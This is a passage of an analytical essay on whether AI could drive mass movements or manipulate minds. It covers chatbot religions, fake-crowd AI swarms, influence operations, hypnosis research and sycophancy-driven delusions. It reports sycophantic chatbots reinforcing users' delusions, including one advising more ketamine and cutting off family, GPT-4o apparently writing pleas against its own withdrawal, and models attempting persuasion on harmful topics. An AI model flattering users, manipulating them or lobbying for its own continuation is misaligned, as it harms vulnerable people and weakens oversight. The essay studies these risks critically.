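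Religious AI is popular. Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*, reported on AI-generated teachers and quoted Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk who thinks AI can offer information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality". Apps such as GitaGPT and ChatwithGod sell religious conversation, and living gurus now have their own chatbots, according to ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026). A Character.AI character called Jesus Christ has had more than 13 million conversations.

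These numbers measure attention. Someone can follow an AI monk on Instagram and enjoy a minute of its advice each morning without ever giving up an evening or a dollar for it. Conversation counts can also overstate the number of users, since one devoted user can have hundreds of conversations.

The most developed example has a human leader. In early 2025 Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic, told his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers about The Architect, a version of ChatGPT based on his writings on sacred geometry and ancient civilisations. *Spiralware*, by the psychiatrist Tom Pollak, describes how The Architect then moved from ChatGPT to Grant's own platform and later to Gaia, a streaming service that sells access to it as a premium feature. It also describes a paid pilgrimage that Grant led to Stonehenge and Glastonbury in May 2026, where participants gathered around a phone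 to consult The Architect.

The chatbot added private conversation to the worldview, audience and journey that Grant supplied. It may well make his followers more loyal, but he had most of them before it existed. Nobody has compared followers who use it with similar ones who don't, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The larger uncertainty is whether a recruit would treat a chatbot as a friend or a stranger, since the Mormon missionaries had far more success recruiting through friends than by knocking on doors. A chatbot can become a confidant within weeks, but it cannot host a dinner where the recruit meets other members.

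### Is a chatbot a charismatic leader?

In *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader* (2026), Morgan Shipley, a scholar of new religious movements, argues that AI can play this role without a stage, a church or disciples. The idea of charismatic authority comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whom people obey because they believe them to have extraordinary gifts. For Weber, this authority depends on followers recognising the gift, whether or not it is real.

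Some chatbots meet that standard. Spiralists believed their persona had rare insight, and they rearranged their days to serve it. Shipley's comparison describes well what can happen between one person and one chatbot.

The comparison between AI and a charismatic leader fails because the leader also connects followers with each other. Everyone at a rally hears the same speech and knows that the others heard it too, so each can guess what the others will do. Private conversations with an AI, even a million of them, don't give people that information. Under Granovetter's threshold model, people who can't see anyone else taking part will mostly not join in.

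The conversations also differ in content. *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) discusses Sam Kestenbaum's reporting for Harper's on Americans who contact spirits through ChatGPT. One man in Mississippi says he was hearing from a spirit named Verya years before ChatGPT existed. The people Kestenbaum met at a convention in Los Angeles saw the machine as a faster Ouija board and did not think it was alive. A spiralist who thinks the chatbot itself is awakening may spend evenings in the same way but believes something quite different.

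Sycophancy also makes it harder for a chatbot to lead a movement, because a leader that agrees with every follower can't steer them all in one direction. Lopez found a few personas that opposed spiralism, and they seemed to be echoing users who opposed it. *Gods in the machine*, an earlier forecast in The Conversation, predicted that the variety of chatbots and doctrines would cause disputes within and among AI sects.

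An operator could avoid much of this by giving every copy of a chatbot the same doctrine and having it tell each user what the others were doing. The Architect already comes close to this. But the operator would then be the movement's leader, and the chatbot would be a tool for carrying out the operator's plans.

### AI swarms and false crowds

If people wait for others before they join a movement, an operator might create fake participants to persuade them. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warned in *Science* of malicious AI swarms, which they describe as large numbers of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they post and adapt to people's responses, all with little human supervision. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the general view. They proposed defences but did not test a swarm on anyone.

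AI has already shown several of the abilities it would need to start or steer a mass movement. The University of Zurich's bots passed as people on Reddit and argued well. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website in a Russian propaganda operation that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite news stories in 2023. The site's output more than doubled, and its articles remained about as persuasive as before. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had groups of language models play a naming game like Centola's. The models settled on a shared name without being told to, and a committed minority could get the group to switch to a different one.

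| Part of an AI swarm | Best evidence | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that pass as people and persuade | The Zurich bots on Reddit | Shown on real users |
| Large amounts of usable propaganda | The Russian website | Shown in a real operation |
| Models that reach agreement among themselves | The naming game | Shown in the laboratory, with no people involved |
| A false majority that changes real people's behaviour | Human accomplices in Asch's and Centola's experiments | Forecast for AI |
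| A changed election result or a new movement | None | Forecast |

Centola's groups switched to a new name for a face when committed members made up a quarter of the group. For fake accounts to make up a quarter of a forum, there must be one for every three real members. That means 100 fakes for a forum of 300 people, which is cheap, but 110 million for a country of 330 million. Real opinions are also harder to change than the name of a face. Even so, small communities seem to be at greater risk than national opinion. A local group, a professional forum or the supporters of a minor party could discover that most of their active members are fake.

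A fake crowd must also win people's trust. Strangers online influence people less than friends do, and people who learn that fake crowds are common may start to discount real ones. The Hong Kong experiment suggests that a fake crowd may even keep real supporters at home.

### What influence operations have achieved

Operations caught so far look less impressive than those forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI said that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on covert campaigns. The reports suggested that the effort involved hundreds of human operators and thousands of fake accounts. In October 2025 the same user had asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools. OpenAI's investigators found some matching posts but little sign that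 people had noticed them. Takaichi's party won a large majority in February 2026.

An operation that employs hundreds of people is closer to a troll farm than to a swarm that runs itself. The election result is weak evidence of the campaign's effect, since a campaign can have some effect and still fail to stop a popular politician. Comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who did not would give better evidence, but such comparisons are very rare for covert campaigns. Most investigators report views, likes and shares, some of which may come from other fake accounts.

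### Extremist recruitment

Extremists use AI mainly to make propaganda. By late 2023 the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism had collected about 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorist and violent extremist channels. In 2024 supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters. Translation and video production used to need skilled volunteers, so AI reduces the skilled labor a small group needs.

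Models are also fairly willing to help with persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports how often they try. In August 2025, four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects. On plainly harmful subjects, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. Later GPT and Claude models tried less often, and Gemini tried more often. The test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

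A chatbot that plays an extremist leader is easy to make. In 2024, Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, described how a Character.AI chatbot posing as an Islamic State commander tried to recruit him, although there was no organisation behind it for him to join.

There is still no good count of the people chatbots have brought into extremist groups. These groups fear informers, so they prefer recruits whom a member can vouch for, and recruits have equally good reason to fear that a friendly stranger is the police. Chatbots may make this distrust worse, because the police as well as recruiters could use them to pose as a thousand friendly strangers.

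### Getting people to act together

Organising a movement involves a lot of dull work, such as booking halls, arranging lifts and reminding people to come. AI agents that can complete a day's software work can handle much of this. In June 2025 agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, tried to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. About two dozen came to a park in San Francisco, where human volunteers helped. The novelty of an event organised by AI was probably much of the attraction. Guests also only had to spend an evening in the park, whereas the Montgomery bus boycott needed people to walk to work for a year.

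The clearest collective action by chatbot users was their campaign to keep GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and they protested so loudly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" received pleas for its return that GPT-4o had clearly written, and found this "a bit hair raising". Lopez at first thought the model had been lucky to attract such devoted defenders, but later became less sure that it was luck.

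The campaign can be explained without assuming that the model planned it. Thousands of customers lost something they loved on the same day, and they knew which company had taken it away and could easily give it back. This gave them a common cause, which their separate conversations had not. People who already used a chatbot to write their posts would naturally use it for their complaints too.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company did not bring it back. TechRepublic reports that spiralist posts then fell sharply, although about half of the accounts Lopez had first recorded were still devoted to the subject. Some users had already moved their personas to other companies' models, and those with a copy on their own computer no longer depend on any company's decision.

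## What can hypnosis and other altered states make people do, and could a model induce them?

Le Bon thought that a leader influences a crowd much as a hypnotist influences a subject. He also assumed, as many people still do, that a hypnotised person cannot refuse. If that were true, a model that could hypnotise its users would not need good arguments or a crowd of followers. Scientists began testing such claims in the eighteenth century, before anyone used the word "hypnosis".

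### Mesmer and the apricot tree

Franz Anton Mesmer, a physician from Vienna, became famous in Paris around 1780 for treating patients with "animal magnetism", an invisible fluid that he said flowed through all living things. He made stroking movements over their bodies. In *Hypnosis and the Occult*, Gibson compares this to magnetising an iron bar by stroking it with a magnet. Many patients had convulsions, and many said they felt better afterwards.

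In 1784 the French king appointed two commissions to investigate. The better-known one included Benjamin Franklin, then the American envoy, and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. In their tests, they worked with Mesmer's follower Charles Deslon and kept people from knowing whether he had magnetised anything.

Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's garden and brought a 12-year-old boy he considered especially sensitive. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and led him to four other trees. He sweated and coughed at the first, felt worse as he went on, and fainted at the fourth, some distance from the magnetised tree. In another trial, a woman had a fit after drinking ordinary water and then calmly drank water Deslon had magnetised.

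The commissioners attributed the violent symptoms to "the imagination called into action", as Peter (2024) recounts in *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine*. They had shown that the fluid was unnecessary and that expectation alone could make a boy faint. Deslon had picked the boy for his sensitivity, so the trial could not show how many other people would have fainted.

### What hypnosis is

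Modern hypnotists rely on words. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person's response depends on the context, the suggestions, and how suggestible that person is. The context includes the person's expectations and the induction, an opening routine that usually includes instructions to relax and focus on the hypnotist's voice. The hypnotist then suggests changes that are supposed to happen by themselves, such as an arm losing all feeling. People who respond strongly often feel that they are not causing the change.

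A hypnotic induction makes people only modestly more suggestible, and its content may matter less than what people think it is. In Cosmic Pancakes' *JOHN F KIHLSTROM INTERVIEW (PART 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom recalls that an earlier researcher, George Estabrooks, meant to play a subject a hypnosis record but put on a Swiss yodeller by mistake, and the subject went into hypnosis anyway. Balaganesh Gandhi and David Oakley (2005) provided better evidence by giving people the same induction under different names. It increased suggestibility more when they called it hypnosis than when they called it relaxation. A chatbot that tried to hypnotise people secretly would lose this advantage because it couldn't tell them it was using hypnosis.

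Researchers measure hypnotic suggestibility by giving people a standard series of suggestions and counting how many they follow. The widely used Harvard scale has 12 suggestions, which progress from simple movements to imaginary sounds and forgetting. About 10% to 15% of people are high responders, and usually only they experience the most dramatic effects, such as hallucinations. The trait is fairly stable. When researchers at Stanford retested former students after 25 years, the old and new scores correlated at about 0.7.

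Psychologists still disagree about whether hypnosis is a special state of consciousness. Peter describes how Theodore Barber, starting in the 1960s, got the usual hypnotic responses just by asking people to imagine things as vividly as they could. Brain scans suggest that people who respond strongly to hypnosis are not just playing along. But the scans do not settle whether hypnosis is a special state, because suggestions can also change brain activity without a hypnotic induction.

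Pain relief is among the best-supported uses of hypnosis. *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* (Rasch and Cordi, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found an effect of d = 1.16 for high responders, 0.64 for medium responders, and a negligible effect for low responders. If pain relief follows a bell curve, the average high responder would get more relief than about 88% of similar people without hypnosis, and the average medium responder more than about 74%.

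Suggestibility predicts other benefits less well. In *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response*, Siewert, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2026) cite an average correlation of r = 0.24 between suggestibility and treatment outcomes, which means suggestibility accounts for only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. In their own depression trial, suggestibility did not predict who improved, but the trial was too small to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

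All these patients wanted the suggestions to work. Someone who uses hypnosis for manipulation needs it to work on people who would otherwise refuse.

### Snakes and acid

In 1939 the psychologist Lloyd Rowland told four deeply hypnotised people to pick up a rattlesnake, and three of them tried. An invisible pane of glass protected them. He also asked 42 people who were not hypnotised to pick up the snake, and all but one refused to go near it. Two other hypnotised people threw sulphuric acid at an assistant when Rowland told them to. P. C. Young reported similar results in 1952. For years these were among the experiments most often cited as evidence that hypnosis can make people do dangerous things.

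But Rowland had pressed the hypnotised people to comply and had not pressed the others in the same way. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, corrected this when they repeated Young's procedure with students in Sydney. They chose six who readily entered deep hypnosis and six who had shown no response to it. Evans told the unresponsive students to fool Orne by pretending to be hypnotised. Orne then ran the sessions without knowing who was pretending, so he could not treat the two groups differently.

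He told each student to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid at Evans. Glass again protected the students from the snake, Orne washed the hand immediately, and the researchers secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid before the throw. They also tested students who knew they were awake and did not have to pretend.

| Group | What Orne's manner conveyed | Reached for the snake | Reached for the coin | Threw the "acid" |
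|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | They would comply | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | They would comply | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Awake | They would comply | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Awake | They would refuse | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hypnotised group the next day, awake | They might well refuse | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The sixth hypnotised student never reached these tasks, because the researchers stopped the session when she became upset at the sight of a harmless lizard.

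The students who only pretended to be hypnotised also did these things, so hypnosis was not necessary. Afterwards, nearly all those who had complied said they had felt safe because they believed responsible scientists would not let anyone be harmed. Some guessed that the snake had no venom, or that Evans would duck. A hypnotised student may throw acid for the same reason, so the act is not evidence that hypnosis has overcome his conscience.

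Orne and Evans doubted that any laboratory could find out whether hypnosis can make people do harm, since volunteers assume that whatever a scientist asks them to do is safe. Hypnosis also seemed to change how the tasks felt. The hypnotised students recalled being more passive and less worried about the consequences than when they were awake, and the students pretending to be hypnotised hesitated more over the snake than they did. With six people in each group, nobody can tell whether that difference would matter in real danger.

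Hypnotised people seem to keep track of what is real. Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, retells a story from the French psychologist Pierre Janet. A deeply hypnotised woman "murdered" several people in front of an audience of judges, using rubber daggers, and powdered sugar in place of poison. After the judges had left, some students told her that she was alone and should undress. Unlike the murders, this would have been real, and she woke up at once.

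Orne also explains that the argument had gone on for so long because each side could explain away the other's evidence. Believers in the power of hypnosis could say that anyone who refused was not hypnotised deeply enough, and sceptics could say that anyone who complied had secretly wanted to. He thought the evidence gave no reason to believe that hypnosis adds to the control a hypnotist already has over a subject, and he compared its possible influence with that of alcohol, therapy or a sexual relationship.

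### Crimes blamed on hypnosis

Court cases avoid the problem that laboratory volunteers feel safe, but they have other problems. *Hypnosis in Interrogation*, Deshere's article for the CIA's in-house journal, describes a young schoolteacher whose neighbour befriended him and then began to hypnotise him. Over five years, the neighbour got him to hand over money and goods, shoot himself in the arm and finally confess to the neighbour's crimes. A court convicted the teacher. He later became suspicious, and a doctor named Kroener hypnotised him again to recover his memories of what had happened.

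Much of the evidence for this case, which looks like the total control people fear, came from memories recovered under hypnosis. Hypnosis can produce false memories and make people more confident of them, so the teacher's account may be partly mistaken. Even if it is accurate, the hypnotist was a close friend who saw him for years.

In a Danish case that Deshere mentions briefly, Palle Hardrup killed two people during a bank robbery in 1951 and blamed a former cellmate who had hypnotised him in prison. A court gave the cellmate a life sentence. Two decades later, Hardrup reportedly told a newspaper that he had made up the hypnosis. People accused of serious crimes have an obvious reason to say that someone else controlled them.

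Orne reviewed the legal cases in 1962 and found none in which hypnosis had led to a crime without a long and intense relationship that could explain the crime. A chatbot that already had such a relationship with a user might therefore gain little by adding hypnosis.

### What the CIA found

The CIA, which was less constrained by ethics than university researchers, tried for over a decade to make hypnosis useful. The Intercept (2026) reports that the agency's first subjects for "advanced" interrogation, in October 1950, were 25 North Korean prisoners of war. The stated goal was to control a person until he would "do our bidding against his will". The research continued under the code names ARTICHOKE and, from 1953, MKULTRA.

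Most of what we know about the CIA's hypnosis work comes from the journalist John Marks, who obtained about 16,000 pages of the agency's records in the 1970s and interviewed some of the people involved. His book *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* describes how Morse Allen, who ran the ARTICHOKE research, took a four-day course with a stage hypnotist and then practised on CIA secretaries after work. Under hypnosis, they stole secret files and gave them to strangers. On 19 February 1954, Allen told one secretary that if she could not wake a sleeping colleague, she would be furious enough to kill her. The secretary picked up a pistol that Allen had left nearby and pulled the trigger, with no way of knowing that it was unloaded.

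According to Marks, Allen himself thought he had shown only that an impressionable young volunteer would obey a legitimate authority whom she trusted to prevent a tragedy. Years later, Orne and Evans reached much the same conclusion about their students.

Allen wanted a test in which the subject's life seemed to be at stake. The CIA considered hypnotising a foreigner into attempting an assassination, but did not go ahead. It also planned to have a friendly police force arrest a hypnotised agent, to see whether his induced amnesia held up under interrogation. The records of that plan become unclear in the summer of 1954, and Marks found no sign that the test took place.

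Allen's successors had more modest aims. In 1959 they considered using hypnosis to help a double agent face questioning in his own country. The official who assessed him thought hypnosis probably could not make him forget enough to be useful, and the CIA did not approve the plan. In 1960 they began a programme to hypnotise people quickly without their knowledge, make them forget, and give them instructions to follow later.

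The only field test of hypnosis in the released records took place in Mexico City in July 1963. Two CIA officers lured an agent to a motel room and tipped his chair backwards so that a hypnotist could rush in and put him in a trance. The hypnotist froze in the next room, and the officers told the agent they had heard a noise and were protecting him.

John Gittinger, who managed the hypnosis research for MKULTRA, told Marks that "predictable absolute control is not possible on a particular individual". Another veteran explained that a programmed assassin would be a poor tool even if the CIA could make one. He would fail when something unexpected happened if he could only follow instructions, but if he were free to adapt, he could also choose to stop. The CIA could hire killers from the Mafia instead.

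Some surviving documents are more favourable. Bunk, a history website, lists a 1952 report on the "successful" use of drugs and hypnosis together in interrogation. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes declassified records, describes a 1954 interrogation in which officers kept an agent under hypnosis and "massive" doses of drugs for about 12 hours, on the pretext of treating his influenza. Consultants later judged that the results apparently justified the risk. But nobody can tell what the hypnosis contributed, because the CIA did not compare such interrogations with similar ones without it.

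The record is also incomplete, because in 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the destruction of seven boxes of MKULTRA research files. Most of the surviving files are financial records or concern earlier projects, and many still have passages blacked out. The officers who spoke to Marks had reason to play down what they had done, so a secret success is possible. But they probably had no dependable method by 1963. If they had, the Mexico City test would have been a strange way to use three years of work.

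Deshere reached a similar conclusion from the published research, finding little or no evidence that anyone could hypnotise people against their wishes. He also noted that hypnotised people can lie. He suggested that a prisoner's belief in hypnosis might be more useful to an interrogator than hypnosis itself, since a prisoner who thinks he has lost control can talk without feeling guilty. This would exploit a popular myth about hypnosis and would not require hypnotising the prisoner.

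### Hypnosis through headphones

A model cannot tip back a chair or slip someone a drug, but hypnosis doesn't normally need either, so a model might be able to induce it if it works without a hypnotist in the room. Deshere reports that one of his psychotherapy patients went into a trance while watching him demonstrate hypnosis on television, which embarrassed her because she was with friends. However, she already knew and trusted him. When he tried to hypnotise four sleeping people without telling them beforehand, three woke up and angrily asked what was going on, and the fourth slept on.

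For willing people, a recording works nearly as well as a live session, at least on tests of suggestibility. In *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?* (Palfi, Moga and colleagues, 2019), 71 students who had already taken a suggestibility test took it again with a 28-minute recording, 45 alone at home and 26 in a laboratory. The average score was 3.13 out of 10 at home and 3.44 in the laboratory. The true difference could be anywhere from 1.2 points in favour of the laboratory to slightly in favour of home.

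Rasch and Cordi tested the suggestibility of 102 students both online and in person, in random order, and found no difference between the two settings. The online groups were on a video call with their cameras on, which is not quite the same as listening alone. The students' online and in-person scores correlated at only 0.44, so a single test often misjudges who is highly suggestible.

They also tested whether practice makes people more suggestible, which could be a concern with a chatbot that talks to someone every night. For two weeks, they asked one group to listen to a hypnosis recording every day, another to practise muscle relaxation, and a third to do nothing special. Average scores fell from 6.1 to 5.1 on the 12-point Harvard scale, and the hypnosis group did no better than the others. The drop was largest among the students who had scored highest at first. Some of that drop is expected,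 because people with unusually high scores tend to score lower when they retake a test.

Kravits (2013), writing about cancer pain in *Hypnosis*, mentions some evidence that recordings are less effective as treatment than a hypnotist in the room. But in a 2025 trial by Gary Elkins and colleagues, women who listened to hypnosis recordings at home for six weeks reported a 53% reduction in hot flashes, measured by frequency and severity, compared with 41% among women who listened to a sham recording. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the hypnotic suggestions.

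Phone app developers have sold recordings like these for years, mostly without testing them. In 2013 Madalina Sucala and colleagues reviewed 407 hypnosis apps, most commonly for weight loss, and found no report that any of them had been tested for effectiveness.

### AI-written scripts and cloned voices

Hypnotherapists have begun to use AI to make recordings. Huetwohl (2026), a German neurologist, played a group trance to an audience of clinicians and then told them how she had made it. ChatGPT had translated her German script into English, and another program had read it aloud in an artificial voice based on a two-minute sample. She had edited the text and added the pauses and music herself. She asked the clinicians whether the trance had felt hypnotic and how learning about the AI had affected their trust. Her slides don't include their answers.

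Alldredge, a psychologist who worked on the hot-flash trial, recommends similar tools in *Practical Masterclass on Using AI in Hypnotherapy*. They include AI drafts of metaphors and suggestions, cloned voices for practice at home, and personalised songs. In both cases a trained person decides what the patient hears.

Neither presentation cites a controlled trial of hypnosis delivered by AI. Such a trial would randomly assign people to a model, a human hypnotist or an ordinary recording. Until someone runs one, the best evidence is indirect. Since people respond to a recorded human voice, willing listeners should respond in much the same way to a good synthetic copy. It is less clear whether a live model could do better by adapting its suggestions to what the listener says. People in hypnosis usually say little, and Siewert and colleagues gave their video groups scripts that were not tailored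 to individuals.

A model's main advantage would be the number of people it could reach. Among a million users, perhaps 100,000 to 150,000 would be high responders, and a model could look for them without paying anyone to run the tests. But each test that Palfi and colleagues ran took about 45 minutes of willing attention. The results would show an operator which users could most easily be made to lose the feeling in an arm, but would be no evidence that those users would hand over their savings.

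### Flashing lights

Other ways of altering people's mental state act on the senses and do not require them to understand or accept a suggestion. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed an explosion as red and blue flashes, about 12 a second, for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, nearly all children. Some had seizures caused by photosensitive epilepsy, a condition in which flashing light can trigger abnormal brain activity. Many had never had a seizure before.

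The flashes probably did not cause every case. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew (2001) pointed out that many children had headaches, nausea or dizziness, which are more typical of mass anxiety than of epilepsy, and that reports multiplied after the news had spread. If they are right, the flashes made some children ill and news of the illness affected others, much as expectation had affected the boy in Franklin's garden.

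A multimodal model could certainly produce flashing video, but any animator could already do that in 1997. Someone can also use it to target a particular person. In 2016 a stranger sent a flashing image to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written about his epilepsy, and it gave him a seizure. This was an assault on a person with a known medical condition, and it did not change his opinions.

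Milder flicker can make healthy people hallucinate. With their eyes closed in front of a bright strobe light, most see moving colours and geometric patterns, and some see whole scenes. Tens of thousands of visitors tried this in Britain in 2022 at an art installation called Dreamachine, after screening for epilepsy. The speed and brightness of the flashes affect the patterns, but the scenes vary between people, and the operator cannot choose them. The effect also requires a powerful lamp and a person willing to sit still with closed eyes, so nobody is likely to induce it covertly over a video call.

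### Images and sentences that a model designs

Researchers can aim much weaker effects more precisely. Tiny changes to many pixels can make image-recognition programs misidentify a picture, for example by labelling a vase as a cat. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, tested whether such changes also influence people. They altered one copy of a picture so that programs would label it a cat and another so that programs would label it something else, then asked people which copy looked more like a cat.

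People chose the "cat" version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They could look for as long as they liked, unlike the students in the iced-tea experiment, who saw a brand name only for an instant. But the bias was small, people had to choose a picture even if neither looked like a cat, and nobody came to believe that the vase was a cat. The effect might matter when someone has no other reason to prefer one picture, such as with two nearly identical product photographs, but the researchers did not test this.

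Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar with sentences. They scanned the brains of five people reading 1,000 sentences. They then used GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, a group of brain areas that respond to language. They searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predictions and showed them to new people. Compared with ordinary sentences, those with the highest predictions produced a response about 86% stronger, and those with the lowest produced one about 98% weaker.

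These effects are large, and the model could be used to raise or lower responses in people it had no data on. But it mainly controlled how hard the brain's language network worked. Sentences with unusual grammar or surprising words produced the strongest responses, and plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch" produced the weakest. A reader may work harder to understand an odd sentence without being any more likely to believe it. A propagandist who chose sentences for their strong effect on the language network might well end up with slogans that are hard to understand.

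To use this method for persuasion, someone would have to train the model to predict beliefs or actions instead of brain activity. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained such a model and used it to pick their chatbot's replies. It needed no brain scanner or trance, and the replies it picked were ordinary arguments.

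## Can long conversations with a chatbot produce delusions?

The effects of hypnosis usually end with the session, but a delusion can last for months. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. It is one of the main symptoms of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. "AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

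Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his story and notes that a support organisation, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases.

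### An echo chamber of one

The most detailed account of how this could happen comes from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*. They describe a loop between the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies:

1. The user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues left them out of a lunch on purpose.
2. The chatbot agrees. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like replies that support what they already think.
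3. The user takes the reply as the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider and becomes more certain.
4. The user's next message is more confident. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so its replies move further toward the user's view. If it has a memory feature, it can carry this into later conversations.

Friends would normally interrupt the loop by disagreeing or changing the subject. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because they often have fewer friends and tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.

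They tested the loop by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both sides of 300 short conversations about the missed lunch. The more paranoid one side's message was, the more paranoid the other side's next message tended to be. But no human took part, and they had instructed the simulated users to show various degrees of paranoia. They acknowledge much of their account is speculative.

The title of their paper refers to folie à deux, a condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the classic form, one person becomes ill first, and a close companion who depends on that person and often has few other contacts comes to believe the same thing. The companion often recovers once the two are apart.

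With a chatbot, the user usually supplies the first idea, and the chatbot acts as the companion. Unlike a human companion, it is available at any hour and has no experience outside the conversation that might lead it to challenge the idea. The comparison also suggests a treatment. Stopping the conversations should help if the chatbot is sustaining the delusion, but it should help less if the user has an illness that would continue anyway.

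### Why agreement looks like evidence

Even someone who reasons carefully can reach a false belief if they misjudge how strongly a chatbot's agreement supports it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that they have found a serious error in modern physics. They ask a chatbot, and it agrees. They assume it is three times as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, each agreement then triples the odds they assign to the idea.

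| Agreements so far | Odds that the idea is true | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is wrong. A chatbot that always agrees would also have agreed with a false idea, so its agreement is not evidence, and the user's confidence should still be 5%. Even if the first agreement had been evidence, the next four would add little, because they come from the same model and its earlier replies are part of its input.

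A little suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose the user thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be honest or to agree with everything, and that an honest chatbot would agree with 60% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. After five agreements, the user is more than 99% sure that the chatbot agrees with everything, and their confidence in the idea has risen only to 5.4%.

### Spirals in ideal reasoners

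Sycophancy is harder to detect in real chatbots because they don't always agree with the user. Chandra and colleagues cite a study in which several leading AI models gave sycophantic answers 50% to 70% of the time. They built a mathematical model to test how such a chatbot would affect someone who reasons perfectly.

Their simulated user starts by giving each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, a 50% chance of being right. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, usually the answer she finds more likely. The chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When it is impartial, it reports one at random; when sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and it may make this up. Chandra and colleagues varied how often it was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each level.

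At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes over 99% sure of the false answer when the replies supporting it outnumber those supporting the true one by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened more often as sycophancy increased. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became certain of the false answer and half became certain of the true one, both for equally bad reasons. A chatbot that was sycophantic only 10% of the time still did detectable harm.

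Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. A chatbot that could report only facts caused fewer spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still select the facts that suited the user. Costello and colleagues saw something similar in real people when a truthful GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories with chosen facts.

The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her work out how much. This greatly reduced spirals. She soon recognized the most sycophantic chatbots, but moderately sycophantic ones still misled her slightly more often than an impartial one did. For this user, a chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

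The remaining danger to an informed user is small, however. If she starts at 50% and her expectations about chatbots are right on average, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1%. The large effects in the model come from users who reason perfectly about everything except how far to trust the chatbot. Real people may also fail to act on their suspicions. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

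Two other assumptions make spirals more likely in the model than in real life. The simulated user hears about the question only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have relatives, doctors and newspapers. The user also starts undecided, while most delusions concern things people would at first consider very unlikely. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals became rarer when the user started out closer to the truth. On the other hand, the model leaves out sleeplessness, drugs, loneliness and mental illness. It therefore shows that sycophancy can be enough to mislead someone, but it can't be used to estimate how many people become deluded.

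### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

The best count so far comes from Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT" in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They then kept the patients with a diagnosis involving psychosis and had three people read the notes, which left 73 patients.

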